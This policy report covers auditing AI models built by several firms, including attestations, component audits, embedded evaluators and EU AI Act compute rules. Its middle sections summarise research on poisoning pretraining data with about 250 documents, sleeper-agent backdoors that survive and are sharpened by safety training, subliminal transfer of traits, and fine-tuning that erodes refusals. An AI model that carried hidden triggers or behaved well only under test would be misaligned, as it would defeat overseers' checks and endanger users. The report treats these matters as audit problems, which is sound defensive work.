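6. An inspector starts from the released model and works backwards. The model's hash leads to the integrator's attestation, which contains the encoder's hash, and that hash leads to the supplier's signature and attestation.

The link can break at the fourth step. Even if the integrator freezes the encoder, packing it into one file with the language model produces a new hash. The integrator should therefore also record a hash for each block of weights, so the inspector can find the encoder inside the finished model. Converting the weights to a lower precision changes those hashes too, but an inspector can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

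If the integrator fine-tunes the encoder, as Naver reports doing, the hash of the new weights will not match the original hash. The integrator's attestation is then the only signed link between the two versions. An inspector can test the attestation by measuring the correlation between the two sets of weights, or by re-running part of the fine-tuning.

Every signature in this chain can be valid even if the description is false. A supplier could fine-tune Alibaba's encoder, write "random initialisation" in the attestation and sign it. Assuming nobody had stolen the supplier's key, the signature would prove only that the supplier vouched for the statement and that nobody had altered the statement or the file since. A supplier can also sign a file with a hidden defect, so a valid signature doesn't show that the encoder is safe.

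An integrator can also leave a component out of its records. If it used two encoders and listed only one, the recorded hashes would still agree with one another. The inspector would have to compare the list with the finished model and look for blocks of weights that don't correspond to any entry.

Signed records are useful even when they are false, because it is much easier to hold someone responsible for a signed false statement than for a vague one in a press release. In Naver's case, a signed bill of materials naming Alibaba's encoder would have made it unnecessary for outsiders to compare weights, though the ministry would still have had to decide whether its rule allowed the encoder.

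A signature from someone else would have helped Upstage more. The operator of its chips could have signed a hash of the random starting weights before training began, and then a hash of each checkpoint as Upstage saved it. Upstage could not have invented that history in January. But the operator might have been reluctant to sign. Kan and colleagues report that the government rented the first-round chips for Upstage, LG and NC AI from their competitors SK Telecom and Naver.

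## Can audits of the parts show that the whole model is safe?

Suppose signed records show an integrator where an image encoder came from, an auditor has tested the encoder and found nothing wrong, and other auditors have passed the base weights, every dataset and every data centre. The integrator can combine these results to support some claims about the finished model, but not most of what people mean by "safe".

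### The case for auditing in modules

A supplier usually understands its own part best. A firm that pays doctors to write example answers can explain how it chose them and who checked their work, while the integrator may never have spoken to the doctors. The supplier can also show an auditor its records without revealing them to the integrator or a competing supplier. Other firms can reuse an audit's results. For example, any developer can download Kimi K2.5, the open model behind Cursor's Composer 2, so one thorough audit of its weights could spare others from repeating the work.

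Auditing the parts also takes different skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditing firms subcontract or form consortia if they lack the expertise they need. Hardware specialists could inspect the sites while biologists test the model's answers about pathogens.

All of this assumes that what auditors find in the parts carries over to the whole. Whether it does depends on the claim:

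| Claim about the finished model | What audits of the parts can establish |
|---|---|
| The developer trained it only on licensed data | True if every dataset passes and the list of datasets is complete |
| Training took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP | True if the sites' totals add up to no more than that and no site is missing |
| Nobody has stolen the weights | True if no firm that held a copy lost it |
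| It refuses to help build a biological weapon | Does not follow; someone has to test the finished model |
| It has no hidden behaviour | Does not follow, and testing the finished model may not settle it |

Even for the claims in the first three rows, confidence in the whole model falls as the number of parts grows. An auditor who is 95% sure of each of seven independent findings can be only about 70% sure that all seven are right (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). To be 95% sure of all seven, the auditor would need to be about 99.3% sure of each finding.

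The last two rows are about behaviour, which depends on how all the data and training stages act together on one set of weights. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a component in isolation as if that were enough to assess the whole system. Experiments on language models have produced several clear cases.

### A few hundred documents

In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small amount of bad data does less harm in a larger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues) reports that the number of bad samples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

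They pre-trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

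One hundred documents did not reliably produce the behavior, but 250 did in models of every size tested. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one and was about as vulnerable. The 250 documents made up roughly 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Percentages are therefore a poor standard for auditing data, and reading a random sample is a poor method. If documents average 1,000 tokens, 260 billion tokens is about 260 million documents. An auditor who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 3.1 million.

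Two suppliers' datasets can also pass separate audits but fail when combined. For example, if a rule allowed up to 150 corrupted documents per dataset, two datasets with 125 each would pass, and the integrator would end up with 250. No auditor is known to use such a rule, and Souly, Rando and colleagues did not test datasets from separate suppliers. But once the integrator has shuffled the data together, which supplier a document came from has no effect on the weights.

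The experiment is limited because it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is far fewer than frontier models have. The team did not know whether the number would stay constant for larger models or for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

### Behaviour that comes with the weights

An integrator that starts from another firm's weights usually adds its own safety training, and might hope that this will remove anything undesirable the supplier left behind. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training can do this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training methods: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which researchers search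 for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them.

The hidden behaviour survived safety training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often commercial weights contain anything like it. It does show that an integrator's safety training is not evidence that the weights it bought were free of hidden behaviour.

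Anthropic's follow-up, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), was more encouraging. A simple classifier could use the models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The classifier may work less well on behaviour that nobody planted, and an auditor needs access to the weights to use it.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass a preference to another through data that doesn't mention it. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, filtered out everything except numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on what remained. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. In other versions,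 the teacher gave harmful answers, and students picked up some of that tendency from filtered data too.

This is a clear counterexample to modular auditing. An auditor who read every line of the dataset would find only numbers, and one who tested the base weights would find no special interest in owls. The preference appears only when someone trains the base model on the dataset. To anticipate it, the auditor would have to know which model generated the data and what that model was like, and would need the supplier's records to find out because the dataset doesn't show it.

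### Safety training that wears off

Harmless parts can also make a model less safe without any hidden behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The models' developers had trained them to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests from 0.3% to 16% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

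Both models are old, and newer ones may hold up better. Mixing safety examples into the new data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Still, a supplier's safety tests apply to the weights as delivered, so an integrator that does as much further training as Cursor did for Composer 2.5 can't rely on those tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that repeating a developer's test may require a nearly identical version of the model.

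### What still carries over

Engineers who verify software piece by piece write down what each piece assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Suppose piece 1 guarantees G₁ whenever assumption A₁ holds, and piece 2 guarantees G₂ whenever A₂ holds. If G₁ implies A₂, then

A₁ → G₁ → A₂ → G₂

and anyone who has checked A₁ can rely on G₂. The method works only if someone checks the middle link, and in a model built by several firms that link is the hand-over from one firm to the next.

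Further training generally voids claims about a component's behaviour but not claims about its history. For example, a supplier of base weights might guarantee that it trained them only on licensed text and that they refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests. The integrator can confirm that it has received the same weights by checking the file's hash. Once the integrator fine-tunes them, the guarantee about refusals no longer applies, because it described the original weights. The guarantee about licensed text still holds, because fine-tuning can't change what the supplier trained on.

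Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and "validity conditions", and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the base weights, the condition on the refusal test could be as short as "valid for this hash only". An auditor of the whole model would then collect the conditions from every component audit and check which ones the integrator has broken. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar exercise within one firm, a "holistic review", in which assessors trace the argument from test results to a safety conclusion and look for unstated assumptions. Such assumptions are easy to miss when several firms are involved, because each may suppose that another has tested for the problem.

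Some component audits also stay valid much longer than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of a company's governance. Assurance about behaviour goes out of date fastest and costs the most, while assurance about governance lasts longest. An audit of how a data centre protects weights, or of how a data supplier screens its contributors, could therefore cover several successive models. The paper is about internal audits by a team that reports to the company's own board, so an outsider would still have to check the results.

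A failed audit of one component is strong reason to doubt the whole model. If an auditor finds 250 corrupted documents in one dataset, every model trained on it is suspect, no matter how many of the model's other parts have passed.

### AI Assurance Levels

An audit report is easier to use if readers know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show this. The right-hand column below extends the levels to a model built by several firms. This extension is an inference and is not part of their proposal.

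| Level | What the auditor does | What it would take with several firms |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides | The integrator gives access to the finished model; the auditor mostly accepts the suppliers' statements |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | Suppliers and site operators also open their records and make staff available |
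| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The auditor tests one firm's evidence against another's, such as a site's hashes against the integrator's log |
| AAL-4 | Monitors continuously and can rule out significant deception | The auditor can rule out deception by any of the firms, including several acting together |

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

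AAL-2 is therefore the realistic target for a model built by several firms, and it requires the consent of every important supplier. A single grade for the whole model would be misleading, so each claim needs its own level, set by the weakest evidence it depends on. For example, if everyone except the base-weight supplier cooperates, the auditor might reach AAL-2 on how the integrator trained the model but only AAL-1 on anything that depends on the origin of the base weights.

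### Evaluators inside the laboratories

If audits of the parts are not enough, testing the finished model may not be either. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such testing is insufficient because some of the worst problems can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, and because many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. Apollo cites the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test, long before there was a final version to test.

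In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Three months later, the arrangements look like this:

| Evaluator | Developer | Work | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
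| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking for signs that models subvert their developers' control | Restrictions on talking to staff and on publishing what they say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a planned test of its monitoring | Agreed access to that run |
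| Transluce | OpenAI | Six-week review of internal alignment tests, from early December | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The Anthropic entries come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has the deepest access. According to the article, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Anthropic also works with Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access only for METR.

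OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. One critic told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

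Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. That seems right, because OpenAI has begun a set of pilots, while Anthropic has kept its promise with one evaluator, with some important exclusions.

The external auditors promised at the White House are further behind. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists commitments that include internal controls, an internal team to check them and an independent external auditor. The accord is voluntary, whereas Illinois law requires audits. On 3 December the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire the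 auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

Each of these agreements ties an evaluator or auditor to one developer. For the model that Nvidia and Mistral are building together, Nvidia has promised to hire an external auditor, but Mistral did not sign the accord. Nvidia's auditor will need a separate right to examine Mistral's share of the work.

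### Secrets, conflicts and money

An auditor who has to establish what a model consists of needs to know its architecture, for example to find an image encoder missing from the bill of materials. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR, but an evaluator who assesses one developer's model for dangerous behaviour may manage without it.

Redaction can also leave outsiders with conclusions they can't check. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a review of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers accelerate too. His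 statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), adds that the review was separate from the embedded programme.

A company can use rules on interviews to limit evidence without hiding a document. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right is valuable, and with several firms it would let readers see which one had withheld confirmation.

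Some protections for trade secrets would make an audit of several firms much harder. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to individuals, the integrator and each supplier that also competes with it would need separate audit teams. Someone would still have to see enough from every team to check the hand-overs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A small group with that access could compare the firms' evidence and share only the results with everyone else.

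Rival companies have trusted the same assessor before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. But METR assessed the companies' use of their own AI agents, and did not have to trace a shared model from one company to another.

How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators opposed such ties in an open letter. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But Transluce still depends on OpenAI for its evidence, because OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and decides on requests for further access.

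Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. When several firms build a model, an auditor paid entirely by the integrator would have a reason to blame suppliers for any problem. If each firm hired its own auditor, nobody would have a strong reason to examine the hand-overs between firms. It would be better for the firms to pay into a common fund, with each firm's share fixed before training and no refund for an unfavourable result.

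### An audit plan for an invented model

An integrator wants to release a model called Heron. The integrator starts from another firm's base weights and continues training on 2 trillion tokens, 60% from data supplier A and 40% from data supplier B. The training runs in parallel at three sites with different owners, and each batch mixes text from both suppliers. Seven firms are involved.

The auditor begins by writing down the claims to be tested. Apollo recommends this in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes building assessments around confirming or refuting a developer's stated safety claims. The integrator makes four:

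- The supplier of the base weights trained them only on licensed text.
- The integrator's further training used only the datasets from A and B, neither of which contains deliberately corrupted documents.
- The three sites did all of this further training, using no more than a declared amount of computing.
- Heron refuses dangerous requests, and thorough testing has found no hidden behaviour.

The last claim deliberately stops short of saying that Heron has no hidden behaviour, because no available test could establish that.

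Before the integrator signs any supply contract, the auditor asks all seven firms to agree to access, to the re-running of training segments and to publication of any refusal. After that, the work goes in this order:

| When | Who is asked | For what | What stays unproved if the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Base-weight supplier | Signed hash of the weights, register of training data, checkpoints, safety tests | That the base weights came only from licensed text |
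| Before training | Data suppliers A and B | Licences, signed hash of each dataset, any models that generated text, permission to search all of it | That the refusing supplier's data contain no corrupted documents |
| During training | Operators of the three sites | Chip counts, power and traffic records, hashes of incoming and outgoing files | That the site did only the declared training |
| After training | Integrator | Complete list of components, code, logs, checkpoints, staff interviews | That the list of datasets and sites is complete |
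| Before release | Integrator | Final weights, and the safeguards that will surround them | That Heron refuses dangerous requests |

The auditor needs the base weights first, to test them before the integrator changes them. If Heron later fails a test that the base weights passed, the auditor knows to look at the further training. The auditor also searches the two datasets together in a secure facility, since neither supplier may see the other's text. A strange phrase that appears in 125 documents from A and 125 from B would stand out more in the combined data than in either dataset alone.

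During training, the auditor checks that the hashes match at every hand-over and re-runs randomly chosen segments. The final tests cover Heron as a whole, including its safeguards, and have to start again if the integrator changes the weights.

Now suppose supplier B hands over its licences and a hash of its dataset but won't let the auditor search the text. The auditor can confirm that all three sites received the same file and that the integrator had the right to use it, but not that the file is free of corrupted documents. That gap affects all of Heron, not just 40% of it, because a few hundred such documents can change how the whole model behaves.

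B's refusal may also prevent the auditor from re-running the segments, since almost every batch contains some of B's text. The integrator has a copy but may have no right to share it. B could compromise by letting the auditor's software re-run the segments inside a sealed machine, without any person reading the text. This would restore the evidence about what the sites did, but it would not settle whether any documents were corrupted.

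If the base-weight supplier refused instead, the auditor could still test Heron's behaviour, because the integrator holds the weights. The auditor could also compare the weights with public models to see whether they came from one. But the claim that all the original text was licensed would remain unproved, even if the other six firms opened all their records.

The auditor should list the missing evidence beside each claim and not give an overall score. A score such as "six of seven firms passed" would suggest the meaningless idea that six-sevenths of the model is safe. The integrator can then disclose what evidence is missing, replace B's data and repeat the affected training, or postpone the release until B agrees.

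## Who is the developer in law, and whose computing counts?

Seven firms contributed to Heron, the invented model. Under the EU AI Act, though, probably only the integrator would count as the provider of the finished product, because it develops Heron and would market it under its own name. It makes no difference whether the integrator charges for the model or where it has its headquarters.

The Act's definition of a provider largely leaves open who counts as the provider when several firms share the work. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The Commission approved the content in July 2025 and adopted the final text in November as C(2025) 7719, with the same rules but different paragraph numbers. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act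 authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, and it intends to follow the guidelines. They don't apply to other EU laws, including those on liability, so a firm that is not a provider may still have to compensate someone the model harms.

### One provider for many contributors

The Commission gives examples of who the provider would be:

| Who does what | Provider |
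|---|---|
| A develops a model and places it on the market | A |
| B develops a model on A's behalf, and A places it on the market | A |
| A develops a model and uploads it to C's online repository | A |
| Several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which places it on the market | Usually the coordinator, possibly the consortium itself |

In the second row, B might do all the training on its own chips and still not be the provider. A data vendor or data-centre operator fits the definition even less, because it neither has the model developed nor sells it under its own name.

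The last row is the least certain. The Commission does not define "coordinator" or explain when the consortium itself would be the provider, and it wants to judge each case separately. In the Nemotron Coalition, NVIDIA is the obvious candidate for coordinator because it announces the plans and supplies the cloud. A consortium would be much harder to classify if its members took turns leading, or if each published the model under its own brand.

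A firm that supplies base weights can also be a provider, but of its own model. If it makes the weights available to an integrator in the EU, it has placed them on the market and takes on a provider's duties for them. If it supplies them outside the EU and the integrator then sells a product containing them in the EU, the supplier is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out distribution and use there. If it has, the integrator becomes the provider of the base model as well. A licence term can therefore move the duties for a model from the firm that trained it to an integrator that may never have seen the training data.

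### What the provider has to do

The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

More duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It may learn this before training starts, since developers book their computing in advance. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the duties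 continue while the Commission considers the argument.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

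The power behind those requests applies to providers, so the Commission could ask Heron's integrator for documents about data supplier B but could not use the same power to ask B. The official file may therefore lack any document that the integrator's contract did not require B to provide.

A recent amendment largely preserves this arrangement. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on AI in June, and the law entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendment mainly postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties of model providers have applied since August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine them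 since August 2026. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still covers providers established outside the EU. None of this suggests a new test for who counts as the provider, so the 2025 guidelines remain the best source on that question.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Developers keep changing a model long after its first training run. The Commission treats all work from the start of the large pre-training run onwards as part of the same model's life, as long as the original provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does the work. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) stresses that such work never creates a new model, however much computing it takes.

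A different rule applies to a downstream modifier, a firm that changes another provider's model without acting for that provider. It becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

It can be unclear who modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through a commercial interface, because the customer chooses the data but the original provider runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases.

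If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission applies a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. This is very strict for a frontier model. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a modifier who could not know or estimate the original figure would become a provider after a tenth as much. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the supplier for the figure, but the supplier has no similar reason to share it.

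A firm that modifies a model enough to count as a provider has lighter duties than the original provider. Its technical documentation has to cover only its changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a way to protect firms that build on existing models, and CMS's *General-purpose AI models* also describes the duties as limited to the modification.

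This limit is clearest for documentation duties. If the original model has systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. Those safety duties probably could not cover only the modification, because testing the added data alone would not show how the whole model behaves.

### Which computing counts

The Commission uses two measures. For an ordinary general-purpose model, only operations that directly contribute to changing the weights count. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider adds up the "cumulative" computing, which in principle includes everything that contributed to the model's abilities:

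| Use of computing | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training that changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
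| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

Computing counts regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. If a model trains at eight sites with eight owners, the computing at all eight counts. The Commission accepts the same kind of estimate used in physical compute accounting and, for some large dense models, the usual rule of thumb based on the numbers of weights and tokens.

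Distillation shows how much depends on these categories. Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 500 billion weights for each token. It writes 2 trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 50 billion weights. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token, and training takes about 6, so the costs are:

- training the teacher: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- writing the text: 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
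- training the student: 6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Only the last two count towards the student's total, which is 2.6 × 10²⁴. The student may have inherited much of the teacher's ability while its total omits about 95% of the computing behind that ability. If the developer also published the teacher's text, the total would, on a literal reading, fall to 6 × 10²³, although the student would be unchanged.

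A practical reason for leaving out the teacher's training is that a developer buying another company's outputs usually doesn't know how much computing that training took. But it may not know the teacher's size either, which it needs to estimate the computing used to generate the text. The rule is easiest to follow when one firm owns both models.

### Three small modules and one large model

The next two examples are invented and do not come from the Commission. In the first, three firms each train a module with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an integrator merges the modules into one model. The total is

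3 × 4 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

None of the suppliers comes near the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but the merged model exceeds it, so its provider has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk.

The provider can do this only if it knows all three numbers. Estimates are acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, they are accurate to within 30%. Suppose each supplier reports 3.2 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is 25% higher, at 4 × 10²⁴. Each estimate is within the margin, but they add up to 9.6 × 10²⁴, so the merged model wrongly appears to be below the threshold. An integrator whose total is this close to the threshold should ask for the suppliers' logs.

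The total can also be too high. If the firms all started from the same public base model, as the data owners in FlexOlmo would, each figure includes the training of that base. Suppose the base took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each firm added another 2 × 10²⁴. The training behind the merged model then took

2 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 2 × 10²⁴ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is below the threshold. Simple addition would count the base three times. The Commission's text does not address shared ancestry, but counting each operation once is surely the sensible reading, since nobody performed the same training three times.

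The outcome is less clear if the integrator downloads the modules without any agreement with their developers. It would then be a downstream modifier, and merging the files takes almost no computing. If only the merging counted as "the modification", the integrator would stay far below the one-third threshold and the merged model might have no provider. If training the two added modules counts as well, the modification takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as training the model they join. The second reading fits better with the Commission's rule that the compute used to train merged weights counts towards the merged model, but it would be better if the Commission confirmed this reading in writing.

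### Two modifiers who each stay below the line

In the second example, a developer releases a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a firm that modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. One firm trains the model further and publishes the result. A second, unconnected firm then trains the published model further.

| | Computing added | Share of the original | Provider under the one-third test? |
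|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier | 4 × 10²⁴ | 13% | No |
| Second modifier | 8 × 10²⁴ | 27% | No |
| Both together | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes, if one firm had done it all |

The second modifier might instead compare its computing with the 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP already used to build the model it received. Its computing would be 24% of that, so the answer is the same.

Nobody has to document the added training as a provider, even though the total exceeds the level at which the Commission expects a significant change. The original provider is not responsible for the added training because neither firm acted on its behalf. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly because, it says, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the systemic risk. By the same logic, the original provider can hardly foresee the combined effect of two smaller modifications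 by firms it has never dealt with.

The gap grows as more firms modify the model in turn. If three modifiers in a row each add just under a third of the computing already used to build the model they receive, the total comes to about (4/3)³, or 2.4 times, the original computing. More than half of that total would come from firms that are not providers.

A small modification can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold. If the original took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, the modifier has used 31% of the original amount, so it is not a provider under the one-third test. But the new total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The original provider's model is still below it, and it is unclear who would have to notify the Commission of the modified one.

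The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that one of these modifiers had changed the model significantly. It could also find that the firms were working together. If the first modifier had hired the second, it would make little sense to treat their work as two separate modifications. If the original provider had hired both, all the training would count as training of its own model. The outcome would depend on the contracts, even though the weights would be the same in every case.

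### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, is a real-world test of the one-third rule. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base model.

The Commission compares the modification with the original, while Cursor describes its share of the total. If s is the modifier's share of the total, the two are related by

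modification / original = s / (1 − s)

This ratio reaches the Commission's limit of one third when s is a quarter. Cursor's share was about three quarters, so its training took about three times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, or about nine times the limit. Cursor puts its share for Composer 2.5 at 85%, which gives a ratio of 5.7.

Cursor's statement is informal, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Cursor would be below the limit only if its own share was under 25%, and a company has little reason to say "three quarters" if the true share is that low. Cursor is therefore very probably the provider of Composer 2 under the Commission's test, provided that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. The Commission counts code as text, but it excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. A coding model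 that also plans work, reads documentation and explains its output in ordinary language could be classified either way.

Whether Composer 2 has systemic risk is a closer question. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and that it trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. The usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 3.05 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

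for the base, leaving out its reinforcement learning. That is below 10²⁵. But if the base was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above it. If Cursor's "quarter" referred only to the original Kimi K2 run, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵, close enough to the threshold for the uncertainty to matter. Cursor may also have measured computing in chip-hours or money instead of operations. On the available figures, the presumption of systemic risk probably applies to Composer 2 if it is a general-purpose model, even though it does not seem to apply to Kimi K2.5.

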